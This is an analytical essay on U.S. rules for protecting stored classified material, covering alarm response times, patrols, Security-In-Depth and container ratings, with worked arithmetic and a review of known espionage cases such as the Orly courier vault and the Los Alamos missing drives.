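Companies may use their own guards, the monitoring station's guards, contract guards or the local police to answer alarms. If the police are the main responders, the department must assure the company in writing that it can respond within the required time. In remote places, police staff may also monitor the alarm without needing clearances. A company representative must then go to the site immediately. If nobody else is available, the supervising agency can approve a plan in which the company's own cleared employees are the only responders. An employee who lives 40 minutes away could not meet any of the limits at night, so such a plan would need either someone close by or an exception.

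Guards from a commercial station need a clearance only if they can get at the material, for instance because they have keys. On arrival, responders must find out whether somebody has broken in and, if possible, help catch him. The rule then depends on what they find:

- If the alarm resets in a reasonable time and there is no visible damage, nobody has to enter, and uncleared guards are enough.
- If the alarm does not reset and there is damage, a cleared team must come, and the uncleared guards must stay until it does. If the team takes more than an hour, the company must report this to the supervising agency by the end of the next business day.

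Neither case covers an alarm that won't reset at an undamaged door, or one that resets even though the door is damaged. A sensible guard would call the cleared team in both situations. A separate provision for commercial stations fills part of the gap by requiring uncleared guards to wait for a cleared representative. If nobody has come after an hour, the guards may leave, but the station must report the incident.

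Checking for visible damage works well against forced entry but is much weaker against covert and surreptitious entry. Somebody with the combination could trip a motion sensor, leave before the guards came and let the door lock behind him. If the alarm reset, the guards could comply with the rule by looking at the door and driving away. The company would still have a record of an unexplained alarm, and a careful security officer would look inside the next morning, but the response rule does not require it. The SCIF rules are better here because they always require an inspection of the inside.

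### Late arrivals and tests

Section 117.15 requires contractors' alarm responders to arrive within the time limit in 80 percent of cases. It does not specify the period over which to calculate this, or how late the other 20 percent may be. If an alarm went off 12 times in a year, about as often as the SCIF limit on false alarms allows, two of the responses could be late without breaking the rule.

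The supervising agency can also allow up to 30 minutes for Top Secret material if traffic or distance legitimately prevents a faster response, and the certificate must show the longer time. Some tolerance is reasonable, since no guard service can prevent snowstorms or accidents. But a thief can choose to come during a snowstorm, and an average over the year's false alarms doesn't guarantee a fast response that night.

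Monitoring stations must keep records of each alarm for 12 months. The records must include when the signal arrived, when the guards left, when they reached the site, who they were, and what they found and did. An inspector can use these records to check whether the guards met the 80 percent requirement. The regulation doesn't require anybody to publish the results, so a company choosing a guard service may have to ask the service for them.

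These records are also less informative when alarms are rare. A system that never gives a false alarm produces no evidence about how quickly the guards come. Timed drills would solve this, but neither section 117.15 nor the alarm-testing rules for SCIFs requires them. The SCIF tests check sensors, switches and covers. Some SCIFs abroad must test their emergency plans twice a year, and those tests may include the guards. An office that wants to know its response time can, with the agency's agreement, set off the alarm on purpose and time the guards. It should probably do this when the response is likely to be slowest, such as at 3 a.m. on a holiday weekend.

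### Where the 15 minutes came from

The 15-minute figure appears in the Department of Defense's proposal of June 1995. For Top Secret material in places not under U.S. government control, it required security forces to respond within 15 minutes "from time of notification". The limit for Secret material was 45 minutes, compared with 30 today, and the storage rule had no 5-minute limit. It was also less clear than it is today when the response time began. "Notification" could mean the moment the signal reached the station or the moment the operator called the guards, and the second reading would exclude the time spent assessing the alarm.

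The proposal gives no reason for either figure. Its stated purpose was to carry out a congressional requirement about new combination locks and the recommendations of a senior panel on physical security that the deputy secretary of defense had set up. The panel may have chosen 15 minutes, or the figure may be older, perhaps from military guard practice or from the separate rules for SCIFs that the director of central intelligence set at the time.

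The 15-minute limit was probably a round number that officials thought a guard force could meet. The Defense Department almost certainly didn't calculate it from the time a break-in takes, because the proposal applied the same limit to a vault with eight inches of reinforced concrete and to a secure room with walls of plaster or wallboard. A thief would need far longer to get through the concrete.

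## How the parts substitute for one another

The storage rules give an office some choice about how to protect its material. If guards cannot reach a cabinet of Top Secret papers within 15 minutes, the office may have someone inspect the cabinet every two hours instead. If the surroundings have enough layers of protection, it may need neither an alarm nor a patrol. Section 2001.43(b), in the eCFR text of July 2026, allows these combinations:

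| Level | Where the material is | What else the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Approved container | One of these: an inspection every two hours; an alarm with responders arriving within 15 minutes; Security-In-Depth and a lock that meets FF-L-2740 |
| Top Secret | Vault | Nothing listed |
| Top Secret | Open storage area with Security-In-Depth | An alarm with responders arriving within 15 minutes |
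| Top Secret | Open storage area without Security-In-Depth | An alarm with responders arriving within 5 minutes |
| Secret | Approved container or vault | Nothing |
| Secret | Open storage area | Security-In-Depth, and either an inspection every four hours or an alarm with responders arriving within 30 minutes |
| Confidential | Any of these places | No supplemental control |

The level of classification changes the supplemental control but not the container. A Class 6 cabinet can hold Confidential, Secret or Top Secret papers. It needs an alarm, a patrol or Security-In-Depth if it holds Top Secret papers, but an office may leave a cabinet with only Secret papers locked and unchecked from Friday evening to Monday morning.

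The rules are unclear in two places. First, it is uncertain whether a room of Confidential papers needs Security-In-Depth. Confidential material needs no supplemental control, but the regulation treats Security-In-Depth as a supplemental control for Top Secret containers and as a separate requirement for Secret open storage. Second, the regulation allows offices to store Secret material in the same way as Top Secret, so an office without Security-In-Depth might try to keep Secret papers in an open room with a 5-minute response. Another sentence requires Security-In-Depth for all open storage of Secret material, which seems to rule this out.

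### The missing entry for vaults

The table shows no supplemental control for a Top Secret vault because the regulation lists none. An earlier version in the Code of Federal Regulations had a separate entry for vaults, which required an alarm and a 15-minute response. That entry is no longer in the text.

ISOO filled the gap with a notice (ISOO, 2012) that applies the container controls to vaults, and it confirmed this in August 2026. The notice is looser than the earlier rule, because a vault that once needed an alarm can now rely on patrols or Security-In-Depth instead.

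The Department of Defense's manual on protecting classified information, as amended in July 2020, lists a vault as sufficient for Top Secret material without any supplemental control. It also requires a risk assessment when an office considers its storage options, which may lead the office to install an alarm. The Air Force's 2022 additions require commanders to assess certain containers and open storage areas, but that requirement does not mention vaults.

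A strong vault does not make up for a missing alarm or patrol. GSA requires a modular vault to provide 15 minutes of protection, which helps only if guards are on their way. A thief with a whole weekend can spend far longer than that on the wall.

### Rooms for open storage

Section 2001.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets these minimum standards for open storage areas:

- **Walls, floor and ceiling.** The builder must use permanent construction, attach these parts to each other, and build them so that a break-in leaves visible evidence.
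- **Doors.** They must be of wood, metal or another solid material. The entrance needs a built-in combination lock approved by GSA, though an agency head may allow other locks for Secret and Confidential material. Other doors lock from the inside, for example with a deadbolt.
- **Vents and ducts.** Openings of more than 96 square inches, if they are also more than 6 inches across at their narrowest, need bars, metal grills, metal sound baffles or an alarm.
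- **Windows.** Any window through which someone could watch classified work needs a covering. Windows within 18 feet of the ground must resist forced entry, but need not be stronger than the walls next to them.

The standards do not specify how long any of these parts must resist a break-in. The Department of Defense accepts plaster, wallboard and plywood for the walls if they run from the true floor to the true ceiling. Otherwise a thief could climb over a partition through the space above a suspended ceiling. But someone with ordinary tools could get through wallboard quickly.

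The rules for vents and windows let an alarm replace a physical barrier. A duct large enough for a person can have either bars or a sensor. In a guarded compound, a ground-floor window does not need to resist forced entry if it is sealed or locked from the inside and an alarm covers it. These substitutions make sense if the aim is to detect an intruder. How they affect the chance of catching him depends on where the guards are, because a sensor, unlike bars, does not delay him.

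If papers are left on a desk, a thief who gets into the room could take a particular document in less than a minute, before guards arrive under either the 5-minute or the 15-minute rule. The shorter limit mainly reduces how much he can take. At 20 pages a minute, he could photograph about 100 pages in 5 minutes and 300 in 15.

### Security-In-Depth as a substitute

In the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency video *NISPOM RULE Video Series #6*, Gillis (2022) compares Security-In-Depth to the layers of an onion. The layers should deter, detect, delay and deny intruders.

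The effect of Security-In-Depth depends on the kind of storage. For a Top Secret container, it replaces both the alarm and the patrol. For Top Secret open storage, it extends the permitted response time from 5 minutes to 15. Secret open storage requires it, along with an alarm or patrol.

A container that relies on Security-In-Depth must have an electromechanical lock that meets FF-L-2740. This makes sense because there may be no alarm or patrol to catch someone who spends hours working on the lock. But the lock does not help against a thief who breaks open the drawer, and the office then depends on someone nearby seeing or hearing him.

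For open storage, the rules in effect allow ten more minutes for a response if there is Security-In-Depth. A container adds the same ten minutes. Without Security-In-Depth, Top Secret papers on a desk need a 5-minute response, while the same papers in a container need a 15-minute response. The match with the forced-entry rating of a Class 5 container, which is also ten man-minutes, is probably a coincidence, because a Class 6 container has no forced-entry rating and gets the same ten minutes.

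To make up for a response that is ten minutes slower, the outer layers would have to detect a thief ten minutes sooner or delay him ten minutes longer after an alarm sounds. A fence with sensors, far from the building, might do this, but a receptionist who checks badges until 6 p.m. would add nothing at night. Section 2001.43 does not set a minimum delay or number of layers, so the official who makes the finding must judge whether the layers are enough.

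That official's agency may otherwise have to pay for faster guards, which gives it a reason to judge generously. The Defense Department limits this to some extent. According to STIG Viewer, a senior official must give written approval of Security-In-Depth specific to each secure room. But the Air Force has delegated these findings as far down as individual commanders and directors, who may themselves be paying for the guards.

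The rules used to require less protection for the surrounding area. Under the Defense Department's proposal in the Federal Register (1995), Top Secret storage needed an alarm or guard only where the U.S. government did not control the area. An area counted as controlled if a cleared government or contractor employee controlled access to the material. A locked government office with one person at the door might have qualified without any other protection.

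### Guards in place of equipment

A person who watches the material can replace locked storage. STIG Viewer's *Storage/Handling of Classified Documents, Media, Equipment* (2026), a copy of another part of the Defense Department checklist, accepts a trained professional guard with the right clearance as an alternative to a safe. A cleared colleague can also look after material that is out of storage, but only if they can see it and know they are responsible for it.

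The Air Force also uses people in place of a broken alarm. If its risk assessment found periodic checks sufficient, staff inspect Top Secret storage every two hours and Secret storage every four until the alarm works again. If the assessment found the alarm necessary, somebody must watch the room around the clock.

A permanent watch gives an immediate response but is expensive. An office that is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays is empty for 123 hours a week, so guarding it during those hours would take at least three full-time guards. Patrolling it every two hours instead would take about 60 inspections a week. Patrols probably suit a military base whose guards already walk the corridors at night, while an alarm would usually be cheaper for a small company.

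### Testing the options by arithmetic

The three options for a Top Secret container can be compared by how long a thief would have to work undisturbed. The figures below are only an illustration. They assume that a Class 5 container holds out for exactly its rated time, and that two attackers can divide the work perfectly. The alarm sounds when they start on the container, and guards arrive 15 minutes later. The thieves do not know when the next patrol will come, and the patrol always notices a break-in that is under way. For a job shorter than the time between patrols,

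chance that a patrol interrupts = working time ÷ time between patrols

| Type of entry | Attackers | Working time | Result with a 15-minute alarm response | Result with a two-hour patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 1 | 10 minutes | Thief finishes 5 minutes before guards arrive | 8% chance of interruption |
| Forced | 2 | 5 minutes | Thieves finish 10 minutes before guards arrive | 4% chance |
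| Covert | 1 | 30 minutes | Guards arrive 15 minutes before he finishes | 25% chance |
| Covert | 2 | 15 minutes | Guards arrive just as they finish | 13% chance |
| Surreptitious | 1 | 20 hours | Guards arrive in the first 15 minutes | Ten patrols during the work |
| Surreptitious | 2 | 10 hours | Guards arrive in the first 15 minutes | Five patrols during the work |

Neither an alarm nor a Class 6 container reliably stops a forced entry. With an alarm, guards might still catch a lone thief if he needs more than five minutes to leave the building. The office can't count on a Class 6 container to resist a break-in for even ten minutes.

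A 15-minute response should stop one person attempting a covert entry, but two people could finish in 15 minutes, just as the guards arrive. Guards who took 16 minutes would be too late to stop them. If a company is allowed 30 minutes to respond, guards who take the full time would arrive 15 minutes after two people finished a covert entry, or 20 minutes after one person finished a forced entry.

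The patrol figures are optimistic because a thief might watch the guard leave. If patrols come exactly every two hours, he then has almost two hours to work, and the chance of interrupting a 30-minute job drops from 25% to zero. The office can prevent this by varying the times. Suppose the gap after each inspection is equally likely to be any length up to two hours. A thief who starts as soon as the guard leaves is back to a 25% chance of interruption, but the average gap is one hour, so the office needs twice as many patrols. The Defense Department's checklist requires random checks for Secret open storage, with no more than four hours between them.

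Patrols are much better against surreptitious entry. An attacker who needs 20 hours would have to stop and hide ten times. Without patrols or an alarm, he might not have to stop at all. An office that closes at 6 p.m. on Friday and opens at 9 a.m. on Monday is empty for 63 hours, more than three times the 20-hour rating for one attacker and more than six times the 10 hours that two would need. This matters for Secret papers in containers, which need no alarm or patrol. It also matters for a Top Secret container that relies on Security-In-Depth, unless the surrounding layers would detect him over the weekend.

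The calculation is less favorable for Secret open storage. A patrol every four hours has a 4% chance of interrupting a ten-minute theft, and the room's walls have no rated resistance time. The option of an alarm with a 30-minute response would reveal the entry sooner, but most thieves would have left before the guards arrived.

### Moving the alarm outward

An office can make up for slow guards by detecting the thief before he reaches the container. The U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Appendix H Classified Document and Materiel Storage*, from an older Army regulation, favors detecting a trespasser outside a vault over detecting someone breaking through it, since guards should then arrive before he gets in. It also allows vibration sensors, which detect an attack on the wall, if they leave guards enough time to respond before the thief gets through.

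The next table shows the delay needed between the first alarm and the start of work on the container. The actual delay must be slightly longer than the figure shown if the guards are to arrive first. The 5-minute column matches no requirement for containers, but an office with guards on site might achieve that time.

| Attack on the container | 5-minute response | 15-minute response | 30-minute response |
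|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5, forced, one attacker | None | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Class 5, forced, two attackers | 0 (a tie) | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Class 6, forced | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Class 5 or 6, covert, one attacker | None | None | 0 (a tie) |
| Class 5 or 6, covert, two attackers | None | 0 (a tie) | 15 minutes |

Suppose the sensors are on the building's outer door. After setting them off, a lone thief needs six minutes to get through a locked corridor and the office door, then ten minutes to break into a Class 5 cabinet. Guards who respond in 15 minutes would arrive a minute before he finished. Two thieves who split all the work evenly would need only eight minutes, so the guards would be seven minutes late. A site that expects two attackers should therefore put sensors further out, strengthen the doors between the sensors and the container, or bring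 the guards closer.

Section 117.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to use door, window and motion sensors, which detect an intruder somewhat earlier than an alarm on the cabinet would. But a motion sensor ten feet from the cabinet adds only seconds of warning. A useful delay requires a barrier between the sensor and the cabinet that takes time to get through. A strong lock on the room's door does not add to this delay if the alarm sounds only when the door opens.

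Outer sensors probably also cause more wasted trips for the guards, because they cover corridors and yards that cleaners, late workers and animals use. An office could reduce these trips by using cameras to check the outer alarms.

### What each option stops and what it only reveals

The arithmetic shows that the options differ in which kinds of entry they stop. In this table, "reveals" means someone learns of the entry after the thief has probably gone. The results apply to a single attacker and a Class 5 container.

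| Storage and control | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret container, two-hour patrol | Reveals within two hours | Usually does not stop it, and may not reveal it | Stops it |
| Top Secret container, 15-minute alarm | Reveals within minutes | Stops it | Stops it |
| Top Secret container, Security-In-Depth | Reveals at next use, or sooner if the outer layers detect the thief | Depends on the outer layers | Stops it overnight; depends on the outer layers over a weekend |
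| Top Secret open storage, alarm | Reveals within minutes | Reveals within minutes | Reveals within minutes |
| Secret container, no control | Reveals at next use | May not reveal it | Stops it overnight, but not over a weekend |
| Secret open storage, four-hour patrol | Reveals within four hours | May not reveal it | Does not reveal it unless a patrol sees the thief |
| Secret open storage, 30-minute alarm | Reveals within half an hour | Reveals within half an hour | Reveals within half an hour |

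The patrol's most serious weakness is that it may miss a covert entry, which conflicts with the purpose of the rules. The inspecting employee needs a clearance, but the regulation does not require training in how to recognize a careful repair, so he may see a closed drawer and report that all is well. The entry would then go undetected until someone examined the container properly.

The rules for contractors sometimes allow uncleared guards to check only the outside of the room and leave, so an alarm can also reveal less than the table suggests.

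The rules therefore treat the options for a Top Secret container as equal, although their calculated protection differs. An inspector must accept a properly run patrol as well as a 15-minute alarm, even though the alarm protects much better against covert entry. Security-In-Depth could be better or worse than either, depending on the site. A fence with sensors and guards close by might stop a forced entry that the other two options would only reveal, but in a building with little protection at night, someone might work on the lock all weekend undetected.

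ISOO may have had good reasons to treat alarms and patrols as equal. Covert entry by a skilled team may be so rare that the difference hardly matters. Patrols also notice things that a sensor does not, such as a cabinet left unlocked. But the regulation gives no calculation to support treating them as equal, and an office that expects a foreign intelligence service to target it should probably choose the alarm.

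### Alternative measures

An office that cannot use any of the listed options may ask the agency head, or a designated official, to approve alternative measures under section 2001.40(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations. For example, an agency with a large classified machine in a remote building, 20 minutes from the nearest guards, might propose concrete walls, sensors on an outer fence and a guard during the riskiest hours.

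The official must consider how sensitive, valuable and crucial the information is, what threats the agency knows of or expects, how vulnerable the material is, and how the benefits of each measure compare with its cost. The regulation does not require numerical estimates of these. The "deter and detect" test for these measures is less demanding than a requirement to show that guards would arrive in time.

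This power does not cover information from foreign governments. An agency that stores another country's secrets in the remote building would have to follow the standard rules or the terms of any agreement with that country. A foreign government would be reluctant to share secrets if an American official could decide alone to protect them differently.

Other agencies that share the information or the building can ask for a description of the alternative measures. Section 2001.44 normally requires an agency to accept another agency's approval of a facility without demanding upgrades, but if the approval included a waiver, exception or deviation, an agency that wants to use the space may insist on steps to reduce the risk. A nonstandard arrangement can therefore save money at first but cause delays later, when another agency wants to move in.

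The Department of Defense's manual gives military commanders more freedom during field operations, letting them protect Top Secret material with any storage devices or controls they consider adequate. It advises them to use risk management in choosing. A unit in a tent may have no realistic alternative, since it can't build a vault or call a commercial guard service.

### Fixed menus and calculated risk

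The storage rules could work differently. Instead of choosing from a short list, each site could estimate its own risk and buy protection to match. A simple version of the estimate is

expected yearly loss = chance of an attempt in a year × chance that the attempt succeeds × cost of the loss

Nobody knows the chance of an attempt, so it is hard to judge whether an alarm is worth buying. Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft of an office's file would cost the country $10 million, and that an alarm and guard service costs $30,000 a year and reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds from nearly certain to nearly zero. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss without the alarm is about $10,000 a year, and the alarm isn't worth buying. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is about $100,000 a year, and the alarm is well worth buying. The office has no data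 to tell which chance is right, since attempts are rare and it may not know about the successful ones.

The damage from the loss is also hard to estimate because it depends on what the foreign service already knows and what it would do with the file, and the office may never learn either. A spy may also change his plans in response to the estimates. If a site calculates that it faces little danger and removes its alarm, it becomes a more attractive target.

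Fixed menus avoid these problems. An inspector can check whether an alarm exists and whether guards arrived on time without judging anyone's forecast. A small contractor with no expert on burglary can comply. Menus also make it harder for a manager to save money by writing an optimistic estimate, although he may still be able to write an optimistic finding of Security-In-Depth. Because every agency uses the same list, one agency can rely on another's approval.

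The main disadvantage of menus is that they don't account for some important differences. The same options apply to a container with one Top Secret page and a container with thousands. An office with a Class 6 cabinet complies if its guards respond to the alarm in 14 minutes, even though nobody has tested the cabinet against force. If the guards take 16 minutes, an office with a concrete vault fails the alarm option, even if the concrete would hold for an hour. The second office could use patrols instead, but that might make it less secure.

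The Defense Department combines the two approaches by requiring a local risk assessment to help choose among the listed options. The assessment must cover at least local threats and vulnerabilities, existing security, how easily someone could reach the material, its value, and the costs and benefits of possible measures. For Secret open storage, STIG Viewer includes in the assessment the potential savings from an alarm and the cost of staff for random checks. The checklist treats a missing alarm, in a room that needs one, as a more serious failure than a missing risk assessment to support an existing alarm.

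This is a reasonable compromise, since a bad estimate can at worst lead an office to choose the weakest listed option. The assessment would be more useful if it also included the timing comparison. An office can time its guards and check whether they would arrive within the container's rated resistance time, without estimating how likely a burglary is. If the guards were five minutes too slow, the office could move a sensor to the outer door or add a second locked door in the corridor.

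The calculation would be harder for open storage, because the construction standards give no resistance times for walls and doors. GSA or ISOO could test common types of wall and publish conservative resistance times. Until then, an office estimating whether guards would reach an open storage area in time should probably assume that the walls add no delay.

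## How well the system has worked

Nobody can check these calculations against real burglaries, because hardly any burglaries of approved containers have become public. The system has been in use for some seventy years, but the available evidence does not prove that it works. That evidence is mostly official statistics, audits, and the histories of spies who were eventually exposed.

The strongest official statement in the system's favor comes from the Joint Security Commission (1994), which reviewed security across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, the commission knew of many cases in which cleared people had taken classified material, but it had "no documented evidence" that a foreign agent had ever broken into a classified area inside the United States.

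The commission concluded from this that the government was often spending too much on physical security. One company already had a fence, roving guards, automated entry checks, and a special room with its own locks and alarm, but a program manager still required an alarm on each of the five drawers of the safe inside the room. During the Cold War, agencies had also routinely granted waivers that let offices keep secrets in cabinets closed by a bar and a combination lock, or leave them out in specially built rooms. The commission found no evidence that these waivers had compromised anything.

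Its statement about break-ins excludes overseas posts, where the risk is higher, and undocumented entries. It is also more than thirty years old.

### What the government counts

The Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO's) annual reports to the president go back to 1979, according to its *Announcing the Publication of ISOO’s Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). They draw on statistics that ISOO gathers each year about every agency's classification program. The number of documents an agency classifies does not measure how often documents are stolen. In its report on fiscal 2018, ISOO said that modernizing its data collection would take several years and need help from the White House.

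The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency recorded 815 security violations at cleared companies in fiscal 2025, according to k4i, a website that covers security rules for contractors. A failure to follow the rules counts as a violation if it could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. By September 2025 the agency had closed about 70 percent of the cases, and the remaining 245 or so had been open for an average of 101 days.

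The definition covers both an unlocked safe and a classified file sent over an ordinary network. A higher count of violations in a later year could mean that companies had become careless or were reporting more honestly. A skilled surreptitious entry would not be counted, because nobody at the company would know about it.

Inspection results have a similar weakness. In the early 1990s, the Defense Investigative Service inspected most contractors every six months, and the Joint Security Commission reported that less than 1 percent of the inspections ended in an unsatisfactory rating. But a company can pass by lying, as the Acme Reporting Company did in the 1980s. Acme transcribed classified testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees. Its messenger Randy Jeffries, who had no clearance, was supposed to tear up old transcripts and put them in a dumpster in an alley. In 1985 he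 took a pile of them home instead and gave the Soviet military office in Washington more than 40 pages as a sample. Better safes would not have stopped him, because the papers had already been taken out of storage to be destroyed.

The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has probably had more audits than any other agency. A presidential advisory board counted about 115 investigations and reports on its security between 1979 and 1999, some by the department itself and others by Congress, the General Accounting Office (Congress's auditors) and independent panels. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) quotes the board's complaint that reviewers had identified critical flaws "over and over and over". Audits can show that a thief could have stolen secrets, but they seldom show whether anyone did.

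### Who the known spies were

The most useful statistics come from a research center that the Defense Department set up in 1986, after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold cipher material for almost 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analyzed the center's database of 209 Americans. The researchers included people whom courts had convicted of espionage or related crimes, and some who defected, died or made a deal before a conviction. They coded each case from press reports, books and other open sources. Herbig divided the spies into three groups by the year they began:

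| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Had a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Had no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Clearance unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |

About two-thirds of the spies had a clearance when they started spying. Of the 62 who did not, 21 worked with somebody who had access, another 16 passed unclassified information, which can still be a crime, and 10 relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. Only five of the 62 stole classified information, and one of those was Jeffries.

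Of the people who succeeded in passing information, 56, or more than a third, kept going for at least five years, which is a poor record for a system meant to detect such losses. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba with his wife Gwendolyn for about 30 years. He usually memorized documents or took notes, but sometimes he took papers home for the night and returned them in the morning. An evening check that the drawers were locked would not have caught him, because a safe with a missing folder looks the same from outside as a full one.

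Herbig finds it encouraging that long spying careers have become rarer, falling from 37 percent of the first group to 18 percent of the last. Part of the fall is probably due to when the study ended. It includes a spy who began in 1970 and lasted 30 years, but it would miss one who began in 2005 and lasted 15.

The database also covers only known spies. Herbig says there are undoubtedly others whom the government has not made public or has not found. The database is therefore better evidence about how spies get caught than about how they steal, because it leaves out anyone who steals from a safe and is never suspected.

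### The sergeant at Orly

At least one foreign service got into an American vault with the help of the man guarding it. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, recruited Army sergeant Robert Lee Johnson in Berlin in 1953. According to Army historian Thompson's *Two Cold War Spies Arrested (5 APR 1965)*, Johnson transferred to the Armed Forces Courier Station at Orly Field in Paris in 1961. The KGB told him to apply for a Top Secret clearance, and the Army granted it.

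The station stored sealed envelopes on their way to and from American bases in Europe. *Vladimir Jushkin*, an account of the case in the Estonian newspaper Postimees, describes a solid steel door with two combination locks and, behind it, a massive safe that opened with a special key. An official who knew the combinations and had the key came to let the staff in. Johnson's colleagues paid him to take duty shifts they disliked, which gave him hours alone outside the vault.

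With the KGB's help, Johnson got past all three locks. On several nights he carried envelopes out to Soviet officers, who photographed the contents at their embassy and returned the envelopes before his shift ended.

The locks failed, but Johnson had months to study them and could work on them undisturbed. The Army was relying on the person on duty to notice an intruder, and that person was Johnson. A second guard would have made the operation far harder, and so would an alarm that sounded somewhere other than at his desk.

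Nobody discovered the thefts by examining the safe. Johnson's accomplice, James Mintkenbaugh, confessed to his brother, who urged him to go to the FBI. Johnson's wife and a KGB defector, Yuri Nosenko, also supplied information. The FBI arrested both men in April 1965. A Defense Department spokesperson later said that if war had come before anyone discovered the losses, the damage "might very well have been fatal".

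### The drives behind the photocopier

The loss of two hard drives at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2000 was a different kind of failure, because nobody could establish whether they had been stolen. The drives, each the size of a deck of cards, belonged in a vault in the division that designs nuclear weapons. They were for an emergency team that disables nuclear devices, and Baker and Hamilton say the information on them could have helped a hostile country design a weapon.

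Staff noticed on May 7 that the drives were gone. They should have reported it within eight hours, but the laboratory's senior managers did not learn of it until June 1. On June 16 searchers found both drives behind a photocopier, inside the division's secure area but outside the vault. They had been out of place for about six weeks, and possibly since January.

Some employees argued that the drives were not "missing" until May 30, when staff established that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. The laboratory's managers rejected this argument. At least some staff apparently thought it acceptable to spend three weeks looking before telling anyone.

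Baker and Hamilton concluded that they did not know how or why the drives had left the vault, or what happened to them while they were missing. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told the Senate there was no evidence of espionage, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). Nothing public suggests that anyone forced the vault. The weak point was control over the people who used it. Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) reported that the FBI planned lie-detector tests for 28 people who could enter the vault alone and 57 who could enter with an escort.

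The emergency team also shared its vault with another program. Baker and Hamilton recommended that the department consider having people sign drives in and out, bar-coding the drives, and limiting access to those who clearly needed it. They thought the written rules were generally rigorous, and perhaps too numerous, but found that nobody was clearly in charge of applying them. Some department officials thought the laboratory was responsible for the team's security, the laboratory thought the department was, and the laboratory's security staff believed the team was exempt from their normal oversight.

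The loss came to light partly by luck. If somebody had copied the drives and returned them the same evening, the May check would have found nothing wrong. Richardson's order that the department encrypt classified drives from then on dealt with that risk better than a stronger door would have.

Inventories can also list items that do not exist. In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two more classified disks missing, and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham halted work with such media across the department, according to AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004). Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

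### Leaks from computer networks

Most of the largest known losses since then have come from computers. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took a large collection of its files and gave them to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, posted classified documents to a Discord chat group in 2022 and 2023.

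All three had clearances and were allowed in the secure buildings where they worked, so they did not need to defeat a safe and would not have set off a burglar alarm. The Air Force's inspector general also found that people in Teixeira's unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need and had not reported it properly, a failure similar to guards responding slowly to an alarm.

Networks also let one person take more. Myers carried home what he could remember or fit in a bag, and the KGB had to return each envelope to Orly before morning. Manning could copy more in a few days than a filing cabinet holds. In Herbig's study, nobody in the first two groups disclosed secrets to the public, while the group that began after 1990 includes seven public disclosures or attempts.

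### Why so few break-ins are known

Few burglaries are known, possibly because the containers kept foreign intelligence services out, because the services had easier ways to get the same information, or because they broke in without anyone noticing.

If strong containers are the main reason losses have been low, offices with weaker storage should have lost more. Cold War waivers provide a rough test, because they let many offices use cabinets that had never passed GSA's tests. The Joint Security Commission found no sign of harm as a result, though agencies granted waivers partly because other protection, such as guards or fences, was good. If strong containers were stopping thieves, there should also be evidence of failed attempts, such as scratched locks and half-drilled drawers, but the commission mentions none.

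If foreign services had easier routes than burglary, they should have relied on people with access, and Herbig's figures are consistent with this. Of the 207 spies whose recruitment is known, 120 volunteered, often by walking into an embassy or telephoning it. A foreign service that receives documents from volunteers has little reason to risk a burglary in Washington. Burglary should then be more common where the service controls the surroundings and the guards are far from home. The commission's evidence on hidden microphones fits this pattern. A classified study of 40 years of searches found few microphones inside the United States and found that the overwhelming majority of technical attacks were overseas.

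The evidence on microphones is also better than the evidence on safes, because teams searched for the microphones. No comparable program seems to have searched ordinary safes for traces of covert entry, and a search could not detect a surreptitious entry anyway.

If foreign services often broke in unnoticed, news of it should still arrive by other routes, such as defectors, confessions and captured files. The Orly thefts came to light in this way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each secret entry has a 10 percent chance of becoming known eventually, independently of the others. Then

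chance that none of N entries is known = 0.9^N

If each secret entry had a 10 percent chance of becoming known, the chance that none had would be 59 percent for five entries, 35 percent for 10 and 4 percent for 30. The commission's finding is therefore compatible with a handful of secret entries, but dozens would be unlikely. This result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. If the figure were 2 percent, the chance that all 30 entries stayed secret would be more than half.

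The known cases best fit the explanation that spies had easier ways to get secrets than opening safes, such as recruiting a clerk. But recruiting is easier partly because safes are hard to open, and if agencies kept Top Secret papers in ordinary desks, burglary might become attractive again. The record therefore supports keeping reasonably good containers, but it can't show whether 20 man-hours of resistance protects secrets better than 10 would, or whether a 15-minute response is better than a 30-minute one.

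### What protects against the people who have access

The government relies mainly on vetting to protect its secrets from its own staff. Millions of people have held clearances since 1947, and Herbig's database lists 138 who spied after receiving one. Even if the true number is several times higher, spying by cleared staff is rare. The figures do not show how much of this is due to vetting, since most applicants would never have spied anyway.

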